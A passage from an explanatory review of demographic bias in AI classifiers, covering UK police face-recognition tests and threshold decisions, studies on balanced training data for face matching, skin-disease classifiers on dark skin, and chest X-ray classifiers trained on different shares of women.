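| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 | 26.8 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. Among Asian volunteers, the rate was lower for women (3.0%) than for men (5.3%), though this difference could be due to chance. Reporting the results only by sex would have shown rates of 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but not that Black women accounted for most of the gap.

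These rates are less precise than the thousands of searches would give if they were independent, because many were for the same person. Each of the 60 Black women in the test appeared in about ten searches. The published standard error implies a true rate for Black women between about 5% and 15%. The gap between the groups is far too large to be chance, but the 0.04% rate for white volunteers represents roughly one false match, so one or two more would have changed the ratio a great deal.

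The Home Office said that the algorithm favoured some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances" and that, at the setting police used, it found the right person in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the police threshold was about 0.80 or lower, because the algorithm found the right person in only 97.4% of searches at 0.85. The overall false positive rate was 2.7% at 0.80 and 32.6% at 0.70.

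False positives are probably more common in police work than in the test, because the police database is about a hundred times larger and the test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. The police database also has a different mix of people, which can widen or narrow the gaps between groups.

### Who ends up on the candidate list

A false match affects the person in the database rather than the person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top false candidate. These candidates usually share the ethnic group and sex of the person in the probe image, so who appears depends on whom the police search for as well as on the algorithm.

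At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of probes from the six groups, 37% of the top false candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory then reweighted the probes to match arrest figures, Black women made up 9% of the false candidates but about 1% of the arrests, while white men made up 29% of the false candidates and 69% of the arrests.

The change in probes cut Black women's share of the list from 37% to 9%, and the laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias. Black women were still overrepresented about ninefold relative to arrests. Some of that overrepresentation comes from the test database, which had as many Black women as white men. When the laboratory removed the threshold, Black women's share fell to 4%.

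### When measures of fairness disagree

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 shrinks the difference between the false positive rates for Black and white volunteers from 39 percentage points to about 5, but raises the ratio between them from about 4 to well over 100. Whether the change makes the system fairer therefore depends on which measure is used. The difference is the better guide to the extra risk for a person in the database, since there are few false matches when both rates are very low, even if the ratio between them is large.

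At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm produced no false positives, but it missed the right person (a false negative) in 13.1% of searches for Black volunteers, 8.7% for white volunteers and 2.1% for Asian volunteers. Asian volunteers had the fewest misses at 0.90, although they had far more false positives than white volunteers at 0.80. A miss may benefit a suspect, but it does harm when police use the tool to identify missing or dead people.

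The laboratory counted an algorithm as equitable if it performed identically across groups, if the differences were not statistically significant, or if they had no practical consequences for people. An algorithm can meet the second criterion more easily in a small test, because a gap has to be larger to be significant when fewer people take part. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the laboratory considered the difference too small to be significant in its sample.

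*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners also found no single measure reliable for assessing demographic bias. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by publishing each group's false match and false non-match rates at the threshold in use, as Grother and colleagues recommend.

### Why police reversed the higher threshold

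Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey describe these events in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal documents they obtained for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

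The next month it reversed the decision. Forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, forces also said that searching the database, "a once effective tactic", gave results of limited benefit at the higher threshold. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

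The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many correct identifications the police lost, because a potential match can be wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine tenths of the false positives and reduced correct identifications by only 1.6 percentage points. Police probably lost more than that, since blurred security camera pictures tend to score lower even against the right person. To judge whether the reduction in false positives justified the loss, they would have needed a test on such pictures with known identities.

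The Home Office relied on human review as its safeguard. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee the forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", the technology news site DIGIT reported.

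### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office also bought an algorithm from Idemia and had the laboratory run the same test on it. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the highest score for two different people was 3051 and the lowest for the same person was 3981, so any threshold from 3052 to 3981 produced no errors.

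The laboratory would need to confirm that result with new people, because it found the error-free range in the same data that it used to measure the errors. Even zero false matches among 60 Black women is consistent with up to about 6% of Black women having one in a similar set of searches. The larger database and poorer pictures could each make the two ranges of scores overlap.

Better evidence comes from settings where both algorithms make some errors. The table compares their false positive identification rates (in per cent) at thresholds where their overall rates are similar.

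| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| White women | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| White men | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Asian women | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Asian men | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Black women | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Black men | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Black women still have the highest rate of false matches with Idemia's algorithm, but the differences between groups are much smaller, and none is statistically significant at this threshold. The new algorithm therefore seems less biased as well as more accurate. At very high thresholds, the groups also differ in how often the algorithm finds the right person. At 7727, it did so in 95.3% of searches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women.

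Neither remedy corrected the faulty algorithm's training data. A higher threshold changes only which scores count as a match. Buying from another company changes the data, the network and the scoring at once. The laboratory did not examine either company's training data, so the case provides strong evidence of an error but almost none about its cause.

### Inspections and new rules in 2026

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO later audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear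 senior oversight for staff*. The forces accepted all of them at least in part.

The Home Office had planned to start operational tests of the new algorithm in early 2026 and had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the database. The inspectors reported in November. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says they found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

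The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human review. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did not look for enough other evidence before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made the results less reliable.

CaraComp reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 14% under the higher threshold, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of search.

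On 4 November 2026, the government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the government will create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

### Do balanced training data give balanced errors?

Researchers have retrained face-matching systems on the same number of faces from each group, which is the fix that NIST's finding about Chinese algorithms suggests. This has generally not produced equal errors across groups.

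In *Racial Faces in the Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2019) built a test with pairs of photographs from four groups, which they called African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Four commercial services made on average about twice as many errors on African faces as on Caucasian ones. The researchers trained a network on a balanced dataset, and it still did best on Caucasian faces. They suggested that features may be harder for networks to extract from darker faces, especially in poor light.

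A follow-up by Wang and Deng (2020), *Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much balancing the training data helped. One training set roughly followed the makeup of the world's population, and the other had 7,000 people from each group. The table gives the percentage of face pairs that the same type of network misjudged after training on each set.

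| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Balanced | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The gap between African and Caucasian faces narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 2.2, almost entirely because the network got worse on Caucasian faces. The comparison does not isolate the effect of balance, because the balanced set was also smaller, with 28,000 people instead of 38,000. The smaller size may be why errors rose for three of the four groups.

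These results are also difficult to apply to police searches because researchers usually score this test by choosing the best threshold for each group separately. A network could do equally well on every group this way and still produce very different false positive rates at one shared threshold, which is where NIST and the National Physical Laboratory found the largest gaps.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained networks on several racial mixes. Training only on African faces produced less bias than training on a balanced set, and mixes with extra African faces also gave more even results. Adding more pictures of people already in the dataset, instead of adding new people, could raise accuracy for all groups, so the number of people in each group does not fully describe a dataset.

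In *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) made seven versions of each of two datasets, with different shares of men and women. They trained a network on each version with each of three training objectives, 42 networks in all, and tested them on three other datasets. Balanced training data did not make accuracy equal for men and women. The gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women, even though accuracy was lower for women. But the mix with the smallest gap did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average.

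That last result means that a developer who chooses training data to shrink the gap could leave women with more errors than another mix would. The experiment also makes it unlikely that a shortage of women in the training data is the main cause of the gap. Another study named differences in hairstyle as a main reason, and those would remain however many women the developer added.

The design of the network also affects the gaps between groups. Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, compared 29 network designs and found that some had much smaller gaps than others after training on the same data. They then used a program to search for designs and training settings that combined high accuracy with small gaps. The networks it found outperformed the other accurate designs and existing methods of reducing bias on both measures. The experiment shows that developers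 can narrow a gap without changing the training data. It does not show that the data are unimportant, because every design was trained on the same data.

Balancing has worked somewhat better in more recent studies. Fournier-Montgieux, Soumm and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Fairer Face Recognition Datasets*, trained networks on generated pictures of people who do not exist, which made the demographic mix easier to control. Balancing that mix reduced the networks' unfairness. In collections of real photographs, groups with equal numbers of faces can still differ in other ways. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, examined test sets that researchers had presented as balanced and found that the groups differed in head pose, brightness and image quality, all of which affect accuracy. The same can happen in training data, so a retraining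 experiment that equalises only the number of faces may be varying several things at once.

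## Skin disease classifiers on dark skin

Balanced training data seldom gave face-matching systems equal error rates across groups, but changing the data had more success with skin cancer classifiers. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that three classifiers did worse on dark skin than on light skin. Further training on more varied pictures closed the gap for two of them. Those classifiers are now old, but researchers still use the study's pictures to test new models.

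### Photographs checked by biopsy

The test set, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), contains 656 photographs of skin lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. In a biopsy, a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it. Biopsy results make much better expected answers than dermatologists' opinions of a picture, which many earlier datasets relied on, because cancers and harmless growths can look alike.

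The researchers built the set in four steps:

1. They searched hospital records for biopsied patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, and retrieved the photographs that the clinics routinely take from about six inches away.
2. Two dermatologists confirmed each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type, using notes from an in-person visit as well as photographs.
3. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the researchers looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same biopsy diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex and within ten years of age, and the diagnoses had to fall within the same three-year period because phone cameras keep improving.
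4. If they found no exact match, they chose a similar kind of lesion, so that the ratio of malignant to benign lesions stayed the same.

The matched set has 208 pictures of light skin, 49 of which show malignancies, and 207 of dark skin, 48 of which show malignancies. Another 241 pictures show skin types III and IV, which the researchers did not match. Photo quality did not differ significantly between light and dark skin.

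Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that is obviously harmless, so the benign lesions in DDI are unusually hard to tell from cancer. That makes the test harder on every skin tone. Poor matching for rare cancers is a bigger problem for the comparison. Common cancers, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, made up 42 of the 49 malignant lesions on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The comparison by skin tone is therefore partly a comparison between common and rare diseases.

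### What the classifiers got wrong

ModelDerm was an existing classifier that the researchers could use only over the internet. They trained the other two themselves. DeepDerm was closely modeled on a well-known classifier from 2017, and the HAM10000 classifier was named after its training set, a public collection of 10,015 pictures.

The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

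| | Earlier test | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Common diseases, light | Common diseases, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

All three did far worse on DDI than on the tests their developers used, even on light skin. They also did worse on dark skin than on light, although a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that only the HAM10000 gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

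The share of cancers each classifier caught gives stronger evidence. ModelDerm caught 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and the 95% intervals (28% to 55% and 6% to 25%) do not overlap. DeepDerm caught 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin. The HAM10000 classifier classified nearly everything as benign and caught almost no cancers on either skin tone, because the threshold from its original test did not suit the new pictures.

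DeepDerm's problem was also partly its threshold, because it was less likely to label any lesion malignant on dark skin than on light skin. It wrongly flagged 62% of benign lesions on light skin but only 32% on dark skin. A lower threshold for dark skin would have caught more cancers but also caused many false alarms, because DeepDerm's AUC of 0.50 there means it distinguished malignant from benign lesions no better than chance.

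Some of the gap came from the rare cancers. When the researchers removed uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's AUC gap disappeared, but the other two classifiers' gaps remained. DeepDerm still detected 71% of common cancers on light skin and 31% on dark skin, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But the 31% is five of only 16 cancers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 56%.

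### What was in the training data

DeepDerm and the HAM10000 classifier were trained mostly on images of white patients, and ModelDerm on images of a mix of white and Asian patients. All three training sets contained mainly common cancers. HAM10000 consists entirely of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. ModelDerm's training data were mostly ordinary clinical photographs, and DeepDerm's were a mixture of the two types.

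Daneshjou and colleagues point out that ModelDerm, whose training data had the most varied patients, was the only classifier without an AUC gap between light and dark skin on common diseases. This is consistent with a shortage of dark skin in the training data causing the gap, but it only shows that the errors match the makeup of the data. ModelDerm also still caught 25% of common cancers on dark skin, compared with 45% on light skin.

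The researchers found evidence against two other explanations for DeepDerm's gap. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, notes that DeepDerm's training data included pictures from the same sites as DDI, so unfamiliar clinics probably did not cause the gap. DeepDerm also did worse on pictures with rulers or pen marks, but rulers and pen marks were less common in the pictures of dark skin.

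The researchers also retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to even out performance between groups, but the gap remained. They took this as further evidence that the data lacked diversity. This evidence is weak because the methods require a group label for each picture, and the training pictures had no skin type labels. The researchers grouped them by source instead, which may have had little to do with skin tone.

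### The repair and how much it proves

The researchers then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 classifier on DDI, meaning they continued training the finished models on its pictures. They used 60% of the pictures for training, 20% to choose the best version of each model and 20% for the final test, with the same mix of skin types and diagnoses in each part. They repeated this with 20 different random splits and averaged the results.

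| AUC | Light skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, before | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The gap closed because the classifiers improved on dark skin without getting worse on light skin. This is a better outcome than that of the face-matching experiment where balancing the data narrowed a gap mostly by raising errors on Caucasian faces.

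It is less clear which property of the new pictures helped. The study does not report fine-tuning the classifiers on an equal number of DDI pictures of light skin only. If that had improved their performance on dark skin just as much, the benefit would have come from Stanford's photographs or its harder lesions. The HAM10000 classifier's AUC rose by 0.20 on dark skin and only 0.02 on light, which suggests that the change in photographs was not the main reason. But rare cancers were concentrated on dark skin, so the classifiers may have improved by learning those diseases rather than by learning what disease looks like on dark skin.

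The test set is also very small, with about 131 pictures in each split, including about ten cancers on dark skin. Averaging over 20 splits makes the result depend less on which ten are chosen, but every split draws them from the same 48 cancers. The published interval for DeepDerm on dark skin, 0.69 to 0.80, therefore understates how much the result could vary with new patients. Some patients also contributed more than one picture, and the paper describes no step to keep a patient's pictures in the same part of the split. The experiment is good evidence that more varied data can repair these classifiers for patients like Stanford's, but pictures from other hospitals are needed to test whether the repair works elsewhere.

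### Doctors' labels are less reliable on dark skin too

Collecting more pictures of dark skin helps only if the labels are right. Three dermatologists who had not seen the biopsy results judged whether each DDI lesion was malignant, and the researchers took the majority vote. The vote identified 84% of the cancers on light skin but only 40% on dark skin. (Those are the figures in the study's table. Its text gives 72% and 59%, but the significance test reported there fits the table.)

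Rare diseases explain some of this difference, as they do for the classifiers. Among common diseases, the dermatologists' votes ranked lesions about equally well on light and dark skin, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81. But the dermatologists called fewer lesions on dark skin malignant, so they caught 62% of the common cancers on dark skin, compared with 93% on light skin.

If a developer had used these votes as training labels, 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin would have been labeled benign, compared with eight of the 49 on light skin. A classifier trained on such data might learn to overlook cancer on dark skin, and adding more pictures labeled the same way would not correct it. A test that used the votes as expected answers would not reveal the problem, because the classifier would score well for repeating the doctors' mistakes. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that biopsy labels may be one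 reason the HAM10000 classifier had the highest AUC on DDI, even though its training data covered fewer diagnoses.

The dermatologists had only a photograph, without the patient's history or an examination, so their results do not measure how well they diagnose in a clinic. But *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* also found lower accuracy on dark skin in a much larger experiment, in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries diagnosed skin diseases from 364 pictures. The dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light.

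One possible reason doctors have more trouble diagnosing disease on dark skin, according to MIT Media Lab's *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease*, is that textbooks and other training materials mostly show lighter skin. Cameras may also contribute, because redness, a sign of many skin diseases, is hard to capture in photographs of dark skin.

The larger experiment also tested whether suggestions from a classifier helped. The classifier's developers had fine-tuned it on 31,219 varied pictures, citing evidence that this can close gaps between skin tones. The suggestions raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but widened the primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between light and dark skin. Doctors who use a classifier may have different error rates across skin tones even if the classifier's own error rates are similar.

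### Collecting pictures through search advertisements

Hospital records include only people who saw a doctor, and datasets of biopsied lesions include only those that worried a doctor. For the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), Google instead recruited people through advertisements in web search, without selecting them by demographic group (*Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, 2024). People submitted 5,033 cases between March and November 2023, with up to three photographs each, according to *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026). SCIN covers more skin types than most public collections and contains many rashes and infections, which the cancer collections lack.

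SCIN's labels, however, are the opinions of one to three dermatologists per case, who each listed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. SCIN gives a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then adds up the weights for each diagnosis and scales the sums to a total of 1. If two dermatologists answer only "eczema" and a third answers only "ringworm", the label is two-thirds eczema and one-third ringworm.

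This records the dermatologists' disagreements, which were common. Dolphin and Knowles took 78 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed and compared each dermatologist's first-choice diagnosis with the combined first choice of the other two. These matched only 28.6% of the time. The 78 cases were harder than average, so agreement across the whole collection is probably higher. Gemini 3 Flash, a low-priced Google model, agreed with the pairs of dermatologists 29.1% of the time, but this score cannot show whether the model or the dermatologists were right.

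Doctors do not normally biopsy an ordinary rash, so expert opinion may be the best label available for much of SCIN. Still, the DDI result gives reason to suspect that these labels contain more errors on dark skin. An evaluator who finds an accuracy gap between skin tones on SCIN therefore cannot be sure how much of it comes from the model and how much from the labels.

### Generated pictures of dark skin

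Other researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of real pictures of dark skin with generated ones. In one version of ISIC, a large public collection of dermoscopic images, only 1,407 of 17,728 pictures show skin of types V and VI. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) describes fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion on those 1,407 pictures and using it to produce 808 more. After these were added to the training data, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.948. But some of the generated pictures were also in the validation set, so the two scores come from different tests. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the generated pictures did harm or whether the classifier improved on real patients.

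*DermDiff* (2025) reports a better result. Its classifiers improved on underrepresented groups after training on real and generated pictures together. Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, turned the 656 DDI pictures into more than 266,000, partly by moving a lesion from one person's skin onto skin of another tone. A classifier trained only on generated pictures reached 86.4% accuracy on DDI, and fine-tuning on real pictures raised this to 90.9%. About 74% of DDI's lesions are benign, so a classifier that always answered "benign" would score about 74%.

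Those 266,000 pictures still contain only the lesions of DDI's 570 patients. Moving a lesion to darker skin can teach a classifier that skin tone does not determine the diagnosis, but it cannot add diseases that DDI lacks. The resulting picture may also look wrong if the disease looks different on dark skin, as inflammation often does.

General-purpose image generators are a poor source of such pictures. Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* reports a study in which four generators made 4,000 pictures of people with named skin conditions in mid-2024. Two dermatology residents judged that only 15% showed the intended condition. Newer generators may do better, but a developer who adds generated pictures without having an expert check them risks adding wrong labels, which doctors' votes can also produce.

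### Skin tone or unfamiliar diseases?

Two later studies suggest that unfamiliar diseases cause more errors than dark skin. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Google researchers found that errors were associated with certain kinds of skin condition but not with demographic factors. The model's accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when they resampled patients' own photographs to match the mix of conditions in its development data.

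In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately with public data. They kept four image models fixed, including one trained on skin cancer pictures, and trained a simple classifier on top of each model for each dataset. The cancer model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each category, was 0.62 on familiar cancer pictures but 0.21 on SCIN's seven categories of condition, where guessing would give about 0.14. On DDI, each model's accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between its best and worst skin tone groups. The worst group was not always the darkest, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

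The small gaps on DDI are weak evidence that skin tone matters little, because the simple classifiers had trained on DDI's own pictures of dark skin. The gaps therefore resemble those that Daneshjou and colleagues found after fine-tuning, and are a poor guide to how a classifier would perform if it had not trained on dark skin. Each group also had only 55 to 77 test pictures. The drop on SCIN is more convincing because it occurred even though the simple classifier had trained on SCIN's own conditions. Adding more pictures of skin cancer on dark skin would still leave a model unable to recognise eczema on any skin tone.

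### Tests of newer models

Tests of newer models still find differences by skin tone, though not always a steady decline from light to dark. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on types I to III than on types IV to VI. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports that a model that answers questions about skin pictures scored 0.53 on type I, 0.49 on type V and 0.48 on type VI, but its lowest score was 0.46, on type II. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that a similar model was right 41.4% of the time on its worst skin tone group in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of pictures from online atlases. The labels in that collection were not confirmed by biopsy, so label errors may affect both results.

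*Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, by Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), reports the most detailed recent test. In February and March 2026, they gave all 656 DDI pictures to two general-purpose models, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. A model earned three points for listing the biopsy diagnosis first, two for listing it second, one for listing it third and none for leaving it out. The table gives the average scores on malignant lesions.

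| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Gemini was clearly the better model on light skin but had no advantage on dark skin. The mix of diseases could explain most of this. If each model did equally well on common cancers whatever the skin tone, and never named a rare one, then given the numbers of common and rare cancers in DDI, Gemini's 2.10 on light skin would correspond to 0.82 on dark skin, and ChatGPT's 1.37 to 0.53. The actual scores, 0.65 and 0.69, are fairly close. The models probably named some rare cancers, so this calculation gives something closer to an upper limit on the effect than an estimate. But ChatGPT did no worse on benign lesions on dark skin (1.02) than on light skin (0.78), which also suggests that dark skin alone did not make the pictures hard to interpret. Scores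 for common cancers alone would help to test this explanation, and Bhagwat and colleagues call for studies that identify which diagnoses contribute to the gap.

They also tested whether stating the patient's skin type in the prompt improved the models' performance. Stating the correct type made no significant difference. When the prompt described light skin as dark or dark skin as light, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its list in ten cases and added it in two, while Gemini dropped it in six and added it in five. The ChatGPT result is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that a wrong note about skin type can make a diagnosis worse even when the picture is the same.

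## Chest X-ray classifiers trained on different shares of women

Extra pictures improved skin cancer classifiers on dark skin, but it was unclear which property of the pictures helped. Research on chest X-rays comes closer to isolating one property of the training data, the share of images that show women. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained the same models on sets with different shares of women and tested them on each sex. Models trained only on one sex did worse on the other. Later studies found that some performance gaps between the sexes have other causes, and that a gap does not always mean a model treats one group worse.

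### The retraining experiment

Larrazabal and colleagues used two public collections. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. CheXpert, from Stanford, has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients. Men account for 56.5% of the NIH images and about 60% of the CheXpert images. In both collections, a program derived the disease labels from radiologists' written reports.

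The researchers built training sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women. They kept the number of images constant and gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, each containing 48,568 NIH images or 27,147 CheXpert images. The main model was DenseNet-121, a standard image network, and two other networks gave the same pattern. They again measured the AUC, here for how well a model ranked images with a disease above images without it.

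Across the 14 diseases in the NIH collection, models did worse on patients of a sex missing from their training data. When a sex made up 25% of the training data, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than at 50%. Raising the share of women from 50% to 100% brought no significant gain for women. Models trained on an even mix did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex.

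The paper plots the AUC values, but its text reports only which differences were significant. The significance tests treat the 20 splits as separate experiments, although they all draw on the same patients, so a very low p-value does not mean a large effect. Women account for 40% to 44% of the images in the full collections, so training on those should harm women less than training on a set with 25% women.

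### Why retraining is better evidence than an audit

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), by contrast, audits a finished model, a publicly available classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), on CheXpert patients. It reports no clear difference between the sexes in false positive rates but a possible one in true positive rates. Even if that gap were certain, the audit would not identify its cause, because women and men may differ in age, severity of disease and image quality as well as in their numbers in the training data.

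Larrazabal and colleagues could instead compare how models trained on different shares of women performed on the same female patients. Whatever makes those patients hard to diagnose is the same for every model, so it cannot explain why the models' performance differs. The network, the number of images and the number of cases of each disease also stayed the same, so the difference must come from the mix of men's and women's images. This is why retraining experiments rank highest as evidence that training data cause an error.

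The experiment does not identify which feature of women's images matters, because exchanging men's and women's images changes everything that differs between them in these collections. Those differences include anatomy and may include age, position and medical equipment. The experiment also does not explain the whole gap between men and women in any one model.

### Do bodily differences explain the gaps?

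For some diseases, the model still did worse on one sex even when it had trained only on that sex. One proposed reason was that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast shadows can mislead radiologists too, especially at the base of the lungs. If breast tissue caused the gap, adding more women to the training data might not close it.

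Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias ...?*, tested this explanation. They trained classifiers on 0%, 50% and 100% women, using ten random splits of each collection, and always tested on equal numbers of men and women. Three results counted against it:

- For pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, models did better on men in the NIH collection whatever the share of women in training. In CheXpert, they did better on women. A bodily difference should favour the same sex in both collections.
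- When the researchers cropped out the lower two fifths of each image, which contained the breasts, the AUC fell slightly for both sexes but the gap remained.
- Models trained to find pneumothorax had a large gap between the sexes only when tested on NIH images, whichever collection they had trained on. Something in the NIH images or labels therefore seems to produce the gap.

The reversal between collections is the strongest result. The cropping result is less conclusive because cropping also removes part of the lungs and leaves other bodily differences in place. Anatomy may still contribute, but these results make it unlikely to be the main cause.

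In both studies, the share of women in training affected performance, strongly for some diseases, and, as in face recognition, balanced training data did not guarantee equal results. Larrazabal and colleagues attributed the drop in performance to structural differences between male and female images, while Weng and colleagues concluded that unknown features of each collection were the main source of the gaps.

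### Repeated patients and wrong labels

Some patients appear repeatedly, up to 184 times in the NIH collection and 89 times in CheXpert. A few very ill people can therefore strongly influence both training and testing. If images of one person end up in both the training and test data, the model may recognise the person instead of the disease.

Such overlap could exaggerate the effect of the share of women, because some women in the test may also be in a model's training data unless it was trained only on men. Weng and colleagues raised the possibility of overlap in the earlier study's splits. They used one image per patient and still found that the share of women mattered for some diseases, so overlap cannot fully explain the effect.

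The labels may also be wrong, because the labelling program could record a sick patient as having no disease if the report said "no change from previous". Weng and colleagues therefore chose an image labelled with the disease whenever a patient had one. This raised the AUC considerably compared with choosing an image at random, which they took as evidence that many "no finding" labels were wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because this choice also gave the models more examples of disease to learn from.

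Wrong labels would produce a gap between the sexes only if they were more common or more harmful for one sex. The evidence on that is mixed. *Radiological Findings of Chest X-Rays During the Hajj Seasons 1444–1445 H/2023–2024 G* reports that the odds of two readers disagreeing were 1.59 times as high for women's X-rays as for men's. But that study did not control for age or hospital, or establish which reader was right. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that disagreement among radiologists was not disproportionately common in any group.

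### Chest drains

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a more specific cause of the pneumothorax gap. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The drain shows on the X-ray, so a classifier can score well by detecting drains instead of the disease. A classifier that relies on this spurious correlation fails on patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

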